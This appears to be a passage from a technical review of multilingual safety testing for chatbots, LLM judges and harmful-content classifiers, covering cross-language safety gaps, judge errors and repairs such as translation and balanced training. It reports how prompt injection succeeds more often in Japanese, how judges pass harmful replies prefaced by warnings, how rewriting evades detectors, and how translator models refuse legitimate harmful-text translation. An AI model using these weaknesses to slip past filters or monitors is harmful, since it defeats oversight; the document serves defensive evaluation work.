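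Some of these responses might be safe only because the chatbot didn't understand the request. The researchers used another language model to check Grok's responses for signs of incomprehension, and it found them in only about 2% of those in the three low-resource languages. With these responses removed, Grok's failure rate was still 6 to 10 percentage points higher in English than in those three languages.

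The reversal also appeared on XSafety, the test set from *All Languages Matter*, again in 22 configurations, this time out of 53. Zhang and colleagues take this as confirmation, but eight Grok configurations dropped out of the group showing the reversal and eight GPT ones joined it. The reversal is probably real, but which models show it depends on the requests as well as the model family.

Government testers found something similar for privacy. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (2026) tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. Both models were generally a little safer in English, but on privacy their shares of acceptable English responses were about 8 and 14 percentage points below those of the best other language. Comparing English with the best of nine other languages exaggerates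 the gap, but the usual pattern is still reversed. English was much safer than Japanese in prompt injection tests, in which text is written to override the model's instructions. Attacks on one of the models succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English.

### How much translation explains

Zhang and colleagues compared $\tau$ with four automatic measures of translation quality. Better translations had slightly smaller gaps, but the correlation was about −0.10, so translation quality explains about 1% of the variation. Native speakers also rated all 945 Chinese, Thai and Bengali translations, and their ratings barely correlated with $\tau$.

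Translation errors are too rare to explain much of the variation across a whole test set, but they can still explain the extreme cases. The native speakers rated only 40 of the 945 translations as poor or unintelligible. Among the 50 largest gaps, the researchers found 6 severe mistranslations, where they would have expected about 2 by chance. In Bengali, a request about hot-wiring a car had become one about warming it up. Its $\tau$ was 8.2, more than five times the gap in the worked example, though part of that may be the judge's error, since a helpful reply about warming up a car isn't dangerous.

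The hot-wiring request also distorts Zhang and colleagues' broader finding that large gaps cluster in physical crimes, with theft at the top. Theft has an average $\tau$ of 4.0 over 18 of the 100 largest gaps, but the hot-wiring request accounts for at least seven of these, in seven different languages. Without those seven, the average for theft falls to about 2.1, lower than for most other kinds of harm. Weapons, with an average of 2.7 over 16 gaps, are a better example of the pattern.

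Cultural mismatch is harder to assess. Native speakers reviewed 30 requests with large gaps and perfect translations, and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. One was for an American's Social Security number, which has no direct equivalent in some countries, and a Bengali reader may not see why it is sensitive. But nobody checked requests with small gaps for mismatches. If mismatches were equally common there, they would not explain the large gaps. Zhang and colleagues treat cultural mismatch only as a plausible contributor.

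The model's predictions also test whether these terms describe anything real. On randomly withheld responses, it distinguished safe from unsafe with an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.89 for the best simple alternative, a lookup of how often each request got a safe response in each language. When the researchers withheld a whole language, the AUC was still 0.875, but the item-specific gaps added nothing there because they can't be estimated for a language without data. The simple alternatives didn't include each request's average safety in the other languages, which might have predicted safety nearly as well.

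### What an average can hide

*AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a benchmark of harmful requests based on government regulation, shows how much less a tester learns from averages alone. It tested 14 chatbots in English, Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese, and scored each response from 0 (full compliance) to 1 (refusal). Among the 12 models without a perfect score, the average was 0.03 lower for all four languages than for English alone. English makes up a quarter of the combined set, so the other three languages averaged about 0.04 lower than English.

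Individual models differed far more than this. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell by 0.12, two models' scores didn't change, and three models scored slightly higher on the combined set, including both DeepSeek models. The DeepSeek results fit the reversal in the Stanford study, though the differences were only 0.03. The benchmark can't show whether Gemini's drop came from the model, the machine translations or the single language model that graded everything. None of the four languages is low-resource, so a small average drop is no evidence about Swahili or Javanese.

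GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00 in every language because moderation filters blocked every request before it reached the model. These scores are the only results in either study that measure something like a detector. The benchmark didn't measure how often the filters block harmless requests, so the scores can't show how good the filters are.

### When a language model can serve as judge

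The joint testing exercise was partly meant to answer this question. A third language model graded the two chatbots' responses, and people then checked its grades. They disagreed with it in more than 5% of cases in six of the ten languages, with the highest rates in Japanese (18.9%), Telugu (15.0%) and Mandarin (10.6%). These disagreements most often arose when a chatbot opened with a warning but then gave harmful help, and the grading model accepted the response because of the warning.

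Even a low rate of disagreement can hide serious errors. The table shows the Japanese team's results for 400 responses from each chatbot.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable responses, according to people | 81 | 30 |
| Of these, caught by the judge | 41 (51%) | 11 (37%) |
| Acceptable responses that the judge rejected | 0 | 0 |
| Agreement on whether a response was acceptable | 90% | 95% |

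The judge's labels matched people's 90% to 95% of the time, but it missed half or more of the unacceptable responses. Its labels would have given the first model a failure rate of 10%, while people found 20%. If a judge like this missed nothing in English, a chatbot that was equally unsafe in both languages would appear to fail half as often in Japanese, which would be a false English reversal.

The judge raised no false alarms, so the Japanese team sees promise in it as a screening tool. But a screen for harmful responses needs to miss very few of them, and the judge missed 40 of the first model's failures. To find those, people would have had to read the 359 responses from that model that the judge passed.

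The human labels have weaknesses too. Annotators could see the judge's verdicts, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. In Korean, four reviewers often disagreed, and some changed their minds when they looked again. The tests date from February 2025 or earlier, so newer judges may do better.

GPT-5.2 seemed to do better in the Stanford study, where its labels for 300 responses agreed with those of two evaluators with kappas of 0.80 and 0.83. But the sample had only 30 responses per language, probably including fewer than ten unsafe ones, which is too few to measure how often the judge misses harm in a given language. Average kappa was 0.73 to 0.80 in Chinese, Thai and Bengali, where native speakers read the responses. In the other non-English languages, the evaluators relied on Google Translate, and agreement was perfect in Arabic, Korean and Swahili. Translation can remove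 subtleties that a judge gets wrong, so the measured agreement in those languages may be too high.

Judges were also less reliable on the items that matter most for diagnosis. When Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro grade the same responses, their agreement (kappa) was 0.45 for the 100 largest item-specific gaps and 0.76 for everything else.

A judge can also apply different standards in different languages. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested five language models on several tasks in 25 languages and measured how consistent their verdicts were across languages. The average kappa was only about 0.3, and consistency was especially poor in low-resource languages. Neither multilingual training nor a larger model directly improved consistency, but combining several judges did.

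Researchers often don't compare a judge with human or reference labels in every language they use it for, a check that would reveal these problems. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used language models as judges in multilingual research. Of these, 23 had made the comparison in at least one language, but some had done so only in the easiest language. One built a judge for five languages and compared it with human ratings only in English.

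A language model can reasonably serve as judge in a language once people have measured its detection rate and false-positive rate there on enough harmful and harmless examples. The judge would have to catch 72 out of 72 harmful examples to show a detection rate of at least 95%, by the same calculation used earlier for filters. Responses that combine a warning with help need a separate sample because judges often fail on them. People should grade the responses in any language where the judge hasn't passed such a test.

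### Applying the method to a detector

The Stanford study and *AIR-BENCH Live* both measure how chatbots respond to harmful requests. A detector instead gives a score and a label, which are simpler to grade because each text has its correct label before the test begins. If a language model supplied those labels, its errors would count against the detector. For example, if the model labeled a phishing email harmless, a correct detection would be counted as a false positive.

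The biggest change is that harmless texts need a separate model. In the Stanford model every request is harmful, so a higher $\theta$ always means a safer chatbot. If success meant labelling a text correctly, a filter that flags nearly everything would have high ability on phishing and low ability on ordinary mail, so no single $\theta$ could describe its performance on both.

Combining the two kinds of text would also hide the effect of language. Suppose a filter catches 90% of English phishing and correctly passes 95% of harmless English mail. In another language, its scores are lower throughout, which makes phishing harder to catch and harmless mail easier to pass, each by 0.8 on the log-odds scale. The filter then catches 80% of phishing and passes 98% of harmless mail. A single model with one language difficulty, fitted to equal numbers of both, would estimate that difficulty at about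 0.4, which is half the true value for phishing and has the wrong sign for harmless mail. Separate models would recover 0.8 and −0.8, which would suggest a misplaced threshold. If both values were positive, the filter would be worse at telling phishing from harmless mail, and moving the threshold wouldn't fix that.

The Stanford model also assumes that a single ability score can describe each test-taker. This held fairly well for chatbots, since those that refused one kind of harmful request tended to refuse others, though the evidence was only borderline on XSafety. It may not hold for phishing filters, since free rewriting helped SpamAssassin but hurt several other detectors. A tester should therefore check whether the filters' errors follow one pattern before fitting the model, and may have to analyse word-based filters and transformers separately.

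The Stanford researchers measured how consistent a chatbot was from ten responses to the same request, but most detectors give the same text the same score every time. The scores can supply some of the missing detail. *β³-IRT* (2019) describes a version of item response theory that uses a classifier's probabilities instead of right and wrong answers. This method could distinguish an email that a filter barely missed from one that it passed with high confidence. Badly calibrated probabilities would distort the results, so the tester would need to check calibration in each language first.

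When the model is used to study rewriting attacks, it also needs a term for voice and another for the combination of voice and language. Without them, a persona that is hard to detect only in Swahili would show up as unexplained gaps on individual items. The anchors also need particular care, because the Stanford method chose them badly when most gaps were in the same direction, as they would be if translation made many phishing emails harder to catch and few easier.

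Few testers will have enough filters to use these methods. With one filter, they can't tell from the data whether the filter is weak or the language is hard, and running it at several thresholds doesn't substitute for having more filters. With five filters, each translated email yields only five results, too few for a reliable estimate of $\tau$. A simpler procedure is to list the emails that most of the filters catch in English but miss in translation, mix them with a random sample of the others, and give them all to native speakers who don't know which are which. If the speakers find many more bad translations or foreign scenarios among the listed emails than in the sample, the test set needs repair before anyone retrains a filter.

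## Repairing the classifier and testing the repair

The right repair depends on what causes the errors. If a language's scores have only shifted, giving that language its own threshold may be enough. If the scores of harmful and harmless messages overlap, the developer has to change the classifier's input or its training data.

| Repair | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Translate, then detect | A translation of every message | The translator garbles, softens or refuses the text |
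| Training in several languages | Translating and checking the examples | Good scores on translated tests, poor ones on native messages |
| Balanced pairs of examples | A harmless partner for every harmful example | False alarms where the training data are poor |
| Training on rewritten messages | New training as rewriting models change | The classifier learns to recognise the rewriter instead of the harm |
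| Evidence outside the text | Access to more data, often private | No help when there is only text |

### Translating messages into English first

The quickest repair is to machine-translate each incoming message into English and score the translation with the existing English-trained classifier. The developer needs no labelled examples in the new language.

In *Translate, then Detect* (2025), researchers at Meta and two universities compared this approach with scoring the original text. They used human-labelled toxic and harmless posts in 17 languages, eight ready-made toxicity classifiers and several translation systems. For each language, they reported the best AUC each approach reached. Below, a "matching" classifier is one trained on the same kind of data as the test posts.

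| Language | Original text, no matching classifier | Translated into English | Original text, matching classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian | 0.64 | 0.85 | – |
| Portuguese | 0.69 | 0.79 | – |
| Arabic | 0.92 | 0.89 | – |
| Turkish | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| French | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Russian | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Kannada | 0.42 | 0.45 | – |

In 13 of 16 languages, translation did better than classifiers trained without data in that language. Against classifiers trained with such data, it did better in 3 of 7 languages and clearly worse only in Russian. The two approaches tied to two decimal places in French and Italian, and translation was 0.01 behind in Spanish.

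Four of translation's 13 wins mean little, because in those languages (Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu) both approaches had an AUC below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. The same was true in Hindi and Hebrew. Without these six languages, translation still won in nine of the remaining ten, so the main finding holds.

The comparison also favored translation, because each figure comes from the combination that did best on the test data. There were at least 16 combinations of translator and English classifier, while several languages had only one classifier for the original text. When the researchers used the same multilingual classifier for translated and original text and chose only the translator, translation did better in 12 of 16 languages. The extra choices therefore explain few of the wins, though they may have exaggerated their size.

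Translation helped more in languages with more text on the web and with better translations, as scored automatically. This makes sense, since a classifier can't detect an insult that the translation leaves out. Translation may therefore widen the gap between well-served and badly served languages. The evidence for this trend is weaker than it looks, though, because a fault in one collection could produce much of it. Six of the seven languages with the least web text are the ones where nothing beat guessing, and five of those six come from that collection. The seventh, Amharic, had the highest AUC of all after translation, 0.99, with a small Llama model as translator. This outlier needs checking before anyone relies on it.

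A language model used as a translator may answer an insult with a polite English refusal if it was trained to avoid harmful content. The classifier then scores the refusal, which contains nothing toxic, and misses the insult. After the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on translation examples, an automatic detector counted fewer refusals in every language. These counts are rough, because people who checked a sample found that the detector was right every time in Thai and German but only 40% of the time in Arabic. In the same sample, the fine-tuned model translated every text.

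Fine-tuning raised the AUC in 11 of the 17 languages, mostly those with plenty of web text, but made detection worse in some low-resource languages. If a translator refuses a message, the operator should treat the translation as missing and send the message to a second translator or a person. Flagging every refused message would be simpler, but it could flag victims' reports that quote the abuse, since a translator may refuse those too.

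Translation adds delay and expense to every message, and it may mean sending private mail to another company. It also changes the wording that the classifier reads. This can help, since most of the word-level attacks in Bhandari and Chen's experiment stopped working after the text was translated into another language and back. But translation can also soften a blunt threat.

### Training in several languages

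The next option is to add labelled examples in several languages to the training set, usually by translating English ones. Nobody can do this for every language, so its value depends partly on how much it improves the classifier on the languages left out.

In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) trained a guard model on 13 languages that is intended for use in 100. They translated a set of harmful requests into all 100 languages, averaged the vectors that the encoder XLM-RoBERTa produced for each language, and sorted the languages into eight groups with similar averages. From each group they chose one or two languages with plenty of available text. They translated about 30,000 labelled English examples into the chosen languages and trained XLM-RoBERTa on the resulting data.

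The larger version of CREST had an average F1 of 86.3 on six English tests. On translations of those tests into eleven low-resource languages that it wasn't trained on, it averaged 84.8, ranging from 82.6 in Icelandic to 86.3 in Javanese. The loss is small partly because of the mix of tests. RedTeam-2k contains only harmful requests, so false alarms can't lower the score, and CREST scored higher on it in the eleven languages (84.2) than in English (82.8). On Aegis 2.0, which mixes safe and unsafe content, its score fell from 85.2 to 81.3. A classifier that flags more content, both safe and unsafe, in unfamiliar languages would produce this pattern, but F1 scores alone aren't enough to confirm that CREST does this.

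Training on more than one language seems to matter more than how the languages are grouped. A version trained only on Hindi averaged 86.3 on six Indian languages, compared with 82.7 for one trained only on Chinese. On six East and Southeast Asian languages, the Chinese version was ahead by less than a point. Training on both Hindi and Chinese beat training on either one alone in both groups.

All the non-English training data were machine-translated, as were the tests in the eleven languages. Scores varied more on datasets with region-specific safety labels. The larger version of CREST had an F1 of 81.8 on IndicSafe but only 56.8 on Cultural Kaleidoscope, where the smaller version scored 69.4. Bansal and Mishra acknowledge this gap. An operator should treat the 100 languages as candidates for testing.

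In *CultureGuard*, Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA tried to make translated training data fit the cultures of its target languages. They used one language model to find the English examples tied to a particular culture, and another to replace names, festivals, food and idioms with local equivalents. Four models then voted on whether each adapted example was safe or unsafe, and the researchers kept it only if the majority matched the original label. They translated the examples into eight languages with Google Translate, which they chose partly because it doesn't refuse harmful text. They then translated each text back into English and dropped it if a guard model's classification had changed. After they added synthetic jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training), the dataset had 386,661 examples.

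They trained the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model on successive versions of the data. The table gives its average F1 on eight sets of test results.

| Training data | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Translated and filtered, no cultural adaptation | 81.7 |
| With cultural adaptation | 82.8 |
| With synthetic jailbreaks as well | 83.1 |
| With full quality filtering as well | 84.2 |

Cultural adaptation added 1.1 points, about as much as the later round of quality filtering. Nearly half of that gain came from the prompts in PolyGuardPrompts, where F1 rose from 74.9 to 78.9. Much of that benchmark is translated from English, so local references may not explain the improvement. On RTP-LX, a test of culturally specific toxic text, the score fell slightly. Adaptation seems worth trying, but these results don't show that it teaches a guard model to recognise local kinds of harm. The researchers adapted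 the English text within a fixed list of harm types, so the adapted text would still leave out any kind of harm not on that list.

They also varied the number of training languages and tested on 17 languages. With English and Hindi alone, F1 on their own prompts averaged 79.1. Adding Arabic and Japanese raised it to 84.3, but adding eight more languages raised it by only another point. All eight were among the 17 test languages, so the model must already have handled most of them well before training on them. But none of the 17 is a low-resource language like Hausa or Sindhi, so the result may not hold for such languages.

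Both teams treat PolyGuard as the guard model to beat. According to Bansal and Mishra, it was trained on 1.9 million examples in 17 languages, a mix of real chatbot conversations and human-checked machine translations. In Joshi and colleagues' comparison, a version of PolyGuard averaged 83.1, about a point behind their final CultureGuard model. PolyGuard led by 5.4 points on prompts from its own developers' benchmark, and CultureGuard led by 5.1 on responses from its developers' benchmark, so the one-point difference in their averages is a poor reason to choose one over the other.

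AI-text detectors need training data that varies in more than language. Macko, Moro and Srba (2025), in *Increasing the Robustness of the Fine-tuned Multilingual Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, trained detectors on nearly a million news articles and social media posts in 44 languages. The machine-written texts came from 16 generators, and some had been paraphrased, translated into another language and back, or altered to fool a detector. The table compares the AUC of the same encoder, mDeBERTa, after narrower and broader training, and includes the AUC of a much larger model after the broader training.

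| Test texts | mDeBERTa, narrower | mDeBERTa, broader | Gemma 2 9B, broader |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, similar to training | 0.994 | 0.996 | 0.991 |
| Social media, similar to training | 0.975 | 0.954 | 0.956 |
| SemEval-2024 collection | 0.831 | 0.867 | 0.945 |
| Mixed collection, over 75 generators | 0.550 | 0.667 | 0.890 |

Broader training lowered mDeBERTa's score by two points on familiar social media posts and raised it by four to twelve points on unfamiliar collections. Gemma did much better, but it is a different and far larger model, so the training data can't explain all of the improvement. On the mixed collection, at a false-positive rate of 5%, the broadly trained mDeBERTa caught 5% of machine-generated texts, no better than guessing, while Gemma caught 52%.

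Broader training reduced performance most in languages with few training examples. On social media posts, it lowered mDeBERTa's AUC from 0.919 to 0.838 in Irish and from 0.869 to 0.773 in Scottish Gaelic. Ren and colleagues saw English scores fall after they added French and Arabic training data. A developer who adds languages therefore needs to retest the classifier on the languages it already handled.

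### Putting every language on both sides

Adding languages to the training data carelessly can teach a classifier a new shortcut. When the developers of HaloGuard, a guard model from Astroware AI, translated only their harmful examples, the model learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of danger. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with almost complete confidence.

The solution in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) is to include both harmful and harmless examples of every language in the training data. If half of the Chinese examples are harmful and half are not, the model can't use the language to predict harm. The developers treat disguises the same way, wrapping both harmful and harmless requests in role-play, claims of authority and odd formatting, so that a story or a persona shouldn't count as evidence either way. However, they translated only the plain requests, so role-play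 is balanced this way mainly in English.

Each harmful request also has a harmless partner that keeps the topic and much of the vocabulary but changes the intent. For a phishing filter, such a pair could be "Confirm your password through this link today" and "We will never ask you to confirm your password through a link". A filter that relies on "confirm", "password" and "link" would score the two alike, so training on both pushes it to use more than those words. The partners in HaloGuard's data put the sensitive topic in a legitimate setting, such as history, journalism, law or fraud prevention.

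The results below come from the developers' own tests of the smaller of two models. The last column gives the share of each group's training examples that were harmful.

| Language group | Harmless flagged | Harmful missed | Harmful share in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 0.3% | 45.4% |
| European languages and Hebrew | 16.2% | 1.0% | 26.7% |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 22.5% | 1.4% | 25.4% |
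| Arabic script | 22.9% | 2.0% | 27.7% |
| Indic | 68.5% | 5.8% | 28.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7% | 8.7% | 30.1% |

In Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Arabic, the model flagged harmless prompts about as often as in English. The developers compare these rates with an English false-positive rate of 4.3%, but that figure comes from different tests, so the 22.1% in the table is the fairer comparison. By that standard, the rule seems to have worked in most groups. It clearly failed in the Indic and Southeast Asian groups, where the model flagged about two-thirds of harmless prompts. The larger model still flagged 60.7% and 52.6%, respectively.

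The last column doesn't support the developers' explanation that this failure came from a shortage of harmful training examples in those two groups. The European and East Asian groups had an even smaller share of harmful examples but far fewer false alarms. Poor translations or weak pretraining in the affected languages could explain the false alarms better. The column also shows that harmless examples outnumbered harmful ones by roughly two or three to one outside English, although the developers describe a ratio of about one to one in each language. Part of this unintended imbalance arose because translation models refused 5% to 20% of the harmful requests in a typical language.

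The table probably covers fewer languages than its group names suggest. Its overall averages almost exactly match those expected from the 17 languages of PolyGuardPrompts, weighted equally. If so, "Indic" means only Hindi, "Southeast Asian" means only Thai, and the seven African languages in the training data have no results. The two evaluations that scored 86.1, which the developers present as independent confirmation of each other, would also be the same evaluation.

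PolyGuardPrompts isn't entirely independent of HaloGuard's training data either. The benchmark is based partly on WildGuardMix, and HaloGuard's developers used nearly 50,000 WildGuard examples as models for the style of their training data. They also checked results on the benchmark throughout development and adjusted the training data in response. The larger HaloGuard scored 88.0 and the best version of PolyGuard 87.1, a lead too small to mean much given how HaloGuard was developed.

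Balancing harmful and harmless examples in each language is still a sound rule, because otherwise a classifier can lower its training error by treating a whole language as suspicious. But balance only removes language as a misleading clue, and the classifier still needs good examples to learn what makes text harmful. The quality of translated examples is hard to check in some languages. In a trial with Amharic, the developers' language model for verifying translations rejected 29 of 30 harmful translations that other checks, including a manual review, found accurate.

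### Training on rewritten messages

A developer can also add harmful messages to the training set that have been rewritten to disguise them. This method adds new text, whereas the robust training described earlier adds noise to the vectors of the training examples.

Chang, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) did this for scam messages in *Scam Shield*. They collected 5,000 messages and expanded them to 20,000, divided equally among ordinary scams, disguised scams and harmless messages. They created the disguised scams through synonym swaps, random deletions, sentence reordering and rewriting by a language model. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the collection, changing only about 0.1% of its weights to save computing time.

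The complete system runs four simpler classifiers before the language model. If all four agree, the system accepts their verdict, and if they disagree, the fine-tuned model decides. The system is fast because most messages never reach that model. However, a good rewrite may fool all four classifiers, because polishing a scam removes words that they may all rely on. If they all label the scam harmless, it never reaches the model trained to detect rewritten scams. An operator could reduce this risk by also sending that model a random share of the messages unanimously labeled harmless.

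Chang and colleagues report that their fine-tuned model beat GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku on disguised scams from an existing dataset. The two commercial models had a few examples in their prompts but no fine-tuning. The result shows that training on rewrites can make a small model better than a model of its time that wasn't fine-tuned. Both commercial models are now several generations old, so the result is weak evidence of how the small model compares with current ones.

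It also leaves open whether the benefit extends to new rewriters and new voices. The test messages came from a separate dataset, which is better than testing on held-out messages from the training set. But the language model's training rewrites all aimed at a similar professional tone, and one test dataset can't represent voices as different as a hurried teenager, a lonely suitor and a police officer. The benefit will probably shrink, since detection rates in Chen and colleagues' tests varied with the model that wrote the phishing. Macko and colleagues' detectors, trained on text from 16 generators, also did worse on a collection with more than 75, although that collection included other kinds of text too.

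A more basic problem with the training set is that Chang and colleagues describe using a language model to rephrase scams but not harmless messages. A classifier can then do well by learning that text polished by a language model is a scam, just as HaloGuard's early version learned that Chinese was dangerous. It would catch disguised scams but also flag an honest job offer that somebody had tidied up with ChatGPT. As with languages, the fix is to add harmless messages rewritten by every model and in every voice used for the scams.

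### Using evidence outside the text

All the repairs so far still leave the classifier relying on wording, which the attacker fully controls. A system can also use evidence that rewriting doesn't change, such as where a link leads, how old the sender's domain is or how an account behaves over time. In a 2026 study of bot detection, rewriting lowered the AUC of a content-based model from 0.842 to 0.785, while the AUC of a behaviour-based model stayed at 0.981.

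The second figure shows how strong behavioural evidence was in that setting, but the lack of change is expected because rewriting a message doesn't alter the behaviour that the model uses as input. Testing the behavioural model's robustness would require an attacker who changes behaviour, for example by posting more slowly.

A simple calculation shows the attraction of combining the two kinds of evidence. Suppose a text filter misses 12% of rewritten phishing, a check of links and senders misses 30%, and the system flags a message if either one does. If their errors are unrelated, the share that gets past both is

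$$0.12 \times 0.30 = 0.036$$

or 3.6%. False alarms add up in the same way, so two checks with false-positive rates of 1% give a combined rate of almost 2%. The errors are rarely unrelated, because a careful attacker who polishes the text may also buy a convincing domain. In Toth and colleagues' experiment, the extra information cut one model's missed phishing by only about a quarter.

Some classifiers have no behavioural evidence to use. A guard model may receive only a single prompt, and a university's AI-text detector only an essay. When several texts come from the same source, the operator can at least score them together, which restored detection against Rivera Soto and colleagues' strongest attack. Behavioural evidence also has its own biases, because people who share a connection, travel often or have just opened an account can look unusual without doing anything wrong. These checks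 therefore need separate false-positive rates for each language and region too.

### Retesting on new languages, voices and rewriters

A repaired classifier nearly always does better on the kinds of messages used to repair it. The retest also has to measure whether it does better on kinds that were not used in the repair, and how often it wrongly flags harmless messages.

Before training starts, the tester sets aside some languages, voices and rewriting models for the test. A reasonable minimum is two or three languages, several voices and two rewriting models from companies whose models produced none of the training data. The languages should include a new script and a low-resource language. Holding out only Portuguese after training on Spanish would make the repair look more general than it is.

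All versions of a message also have to stay in the same split. If the English original of a scam message is in the training set and its Swahili translation is in the test set, the classifier may catch the translation because it recognises the scam, not because it can handle Swahili. HaloGuard's developers put each request in the same split as its harmless partner, rewrites and translations.

The tester then runs the old and the repaired classifier on the same messages, changing one thing at a time. The figures below are invented and describe a phishing filter trained on rewritten messages in several languages.

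| Test messages | Detection before | Detection after | False positives before | False positives after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English | 97% | 96% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Same languages, voices and rewriters as in training | 70% | 90% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| New languages | 68% | 80% | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| New voices | 71% | 86% | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| New rewriting models | 69% | 74% | 1.0% | 1.1% |

The repair improves the filter by 20 points on familiar material and 15 on new voices, but only 5 on new rewriting models. The filter has apparently learned much that is specific to the models that produced its training examples. Adding examples from more rewriting models might improve that last result, but adding more voices wouldn't help much.

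Retraining raises detection in the new languages by 12 points but triples false positives, from 1% to 3%. If 1% of 10,000 messages in those languages are phishing, the repaired filter catches 12 more of them and wrongly flags 198 more harmless ones. To check whether retraining helped, the tester should lower the old filter's threshold until it also flags 3% of harmless mail in those languages. If the old filter then catches about 80% of the phishing, as the repaired one does, retraining worked no better than lowering the threshold.

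A further test set should combine a new language, a new voice and a new rewriting model, since attackers can make more than one change. The earlier rule for planning sample sizes applies to each row separately, for both phishing and harmless messages.

The harmless messages should include both the harmless partners, translated and rewritten like the phishing, and ordinary mail in each language, written by people who weren't thinking about filters. Macko and colleagues' results show why both familiar and unfamiliar traffic matter. With one fixed threshold, their best detector wrongly flagged 3.8% of human-written news articles and 22.2% of the human-written texts in the mixed collection.

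The held-out set becomes a weaker test each time developers use it to improve the classifier. HaloGuard's developers adjusted their training data in response to PolyGuardPrompts, and Macko and colleagues chose which version of each detector to keep by testing on 2,000 texts drawn from the same mixture as one of their final tests. Both are sensible ways to develop a classifier, but they make those tests less independent. Developers need one set for repeated checks and another that they use only once, after fixing the threshold and writing down what result would count as success.

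Correcting the labels after seeing the results can also spoil the test. HaloGuard's developers reviewed 1,420 of its errors and decided that 77% of the apparent misses were mistakes in the benchmarks. They may often be right, since benchmarks contain bad labels. But reviewing only the errors is very unlikely to lower the score, because it leaves out cases where a wrong label made a wrong verdict look correct. Reviewers should also check a random sample of the verdicts counted as correct, without knowing what the classifier decided.

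A fixed test set contains only rewrites collected earlier, but an attacker can keep trying new ones until a message gets through. After the fixed test, an authorised team should therefore attack both the repaired filter and the old one directly, with the same limit on attempts per message. If the old filter fails after 5 attempts on average and the new one after 50, the repair has made evasion harder, even if both eventually fail.

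The last step is to run the repaired filter alongside the old one on live mail without letting it block anything. People who read the language then review a sample of the messages that the two filters classify differently. This takes far less work than reviewing everything and quickly reveals harmless newsletters, bank notices or dialects that the repaired filter has started to flag. The reviewers should also read some of the messages that both filters passed, because a rewrite that evades both won't appear in the first sample.
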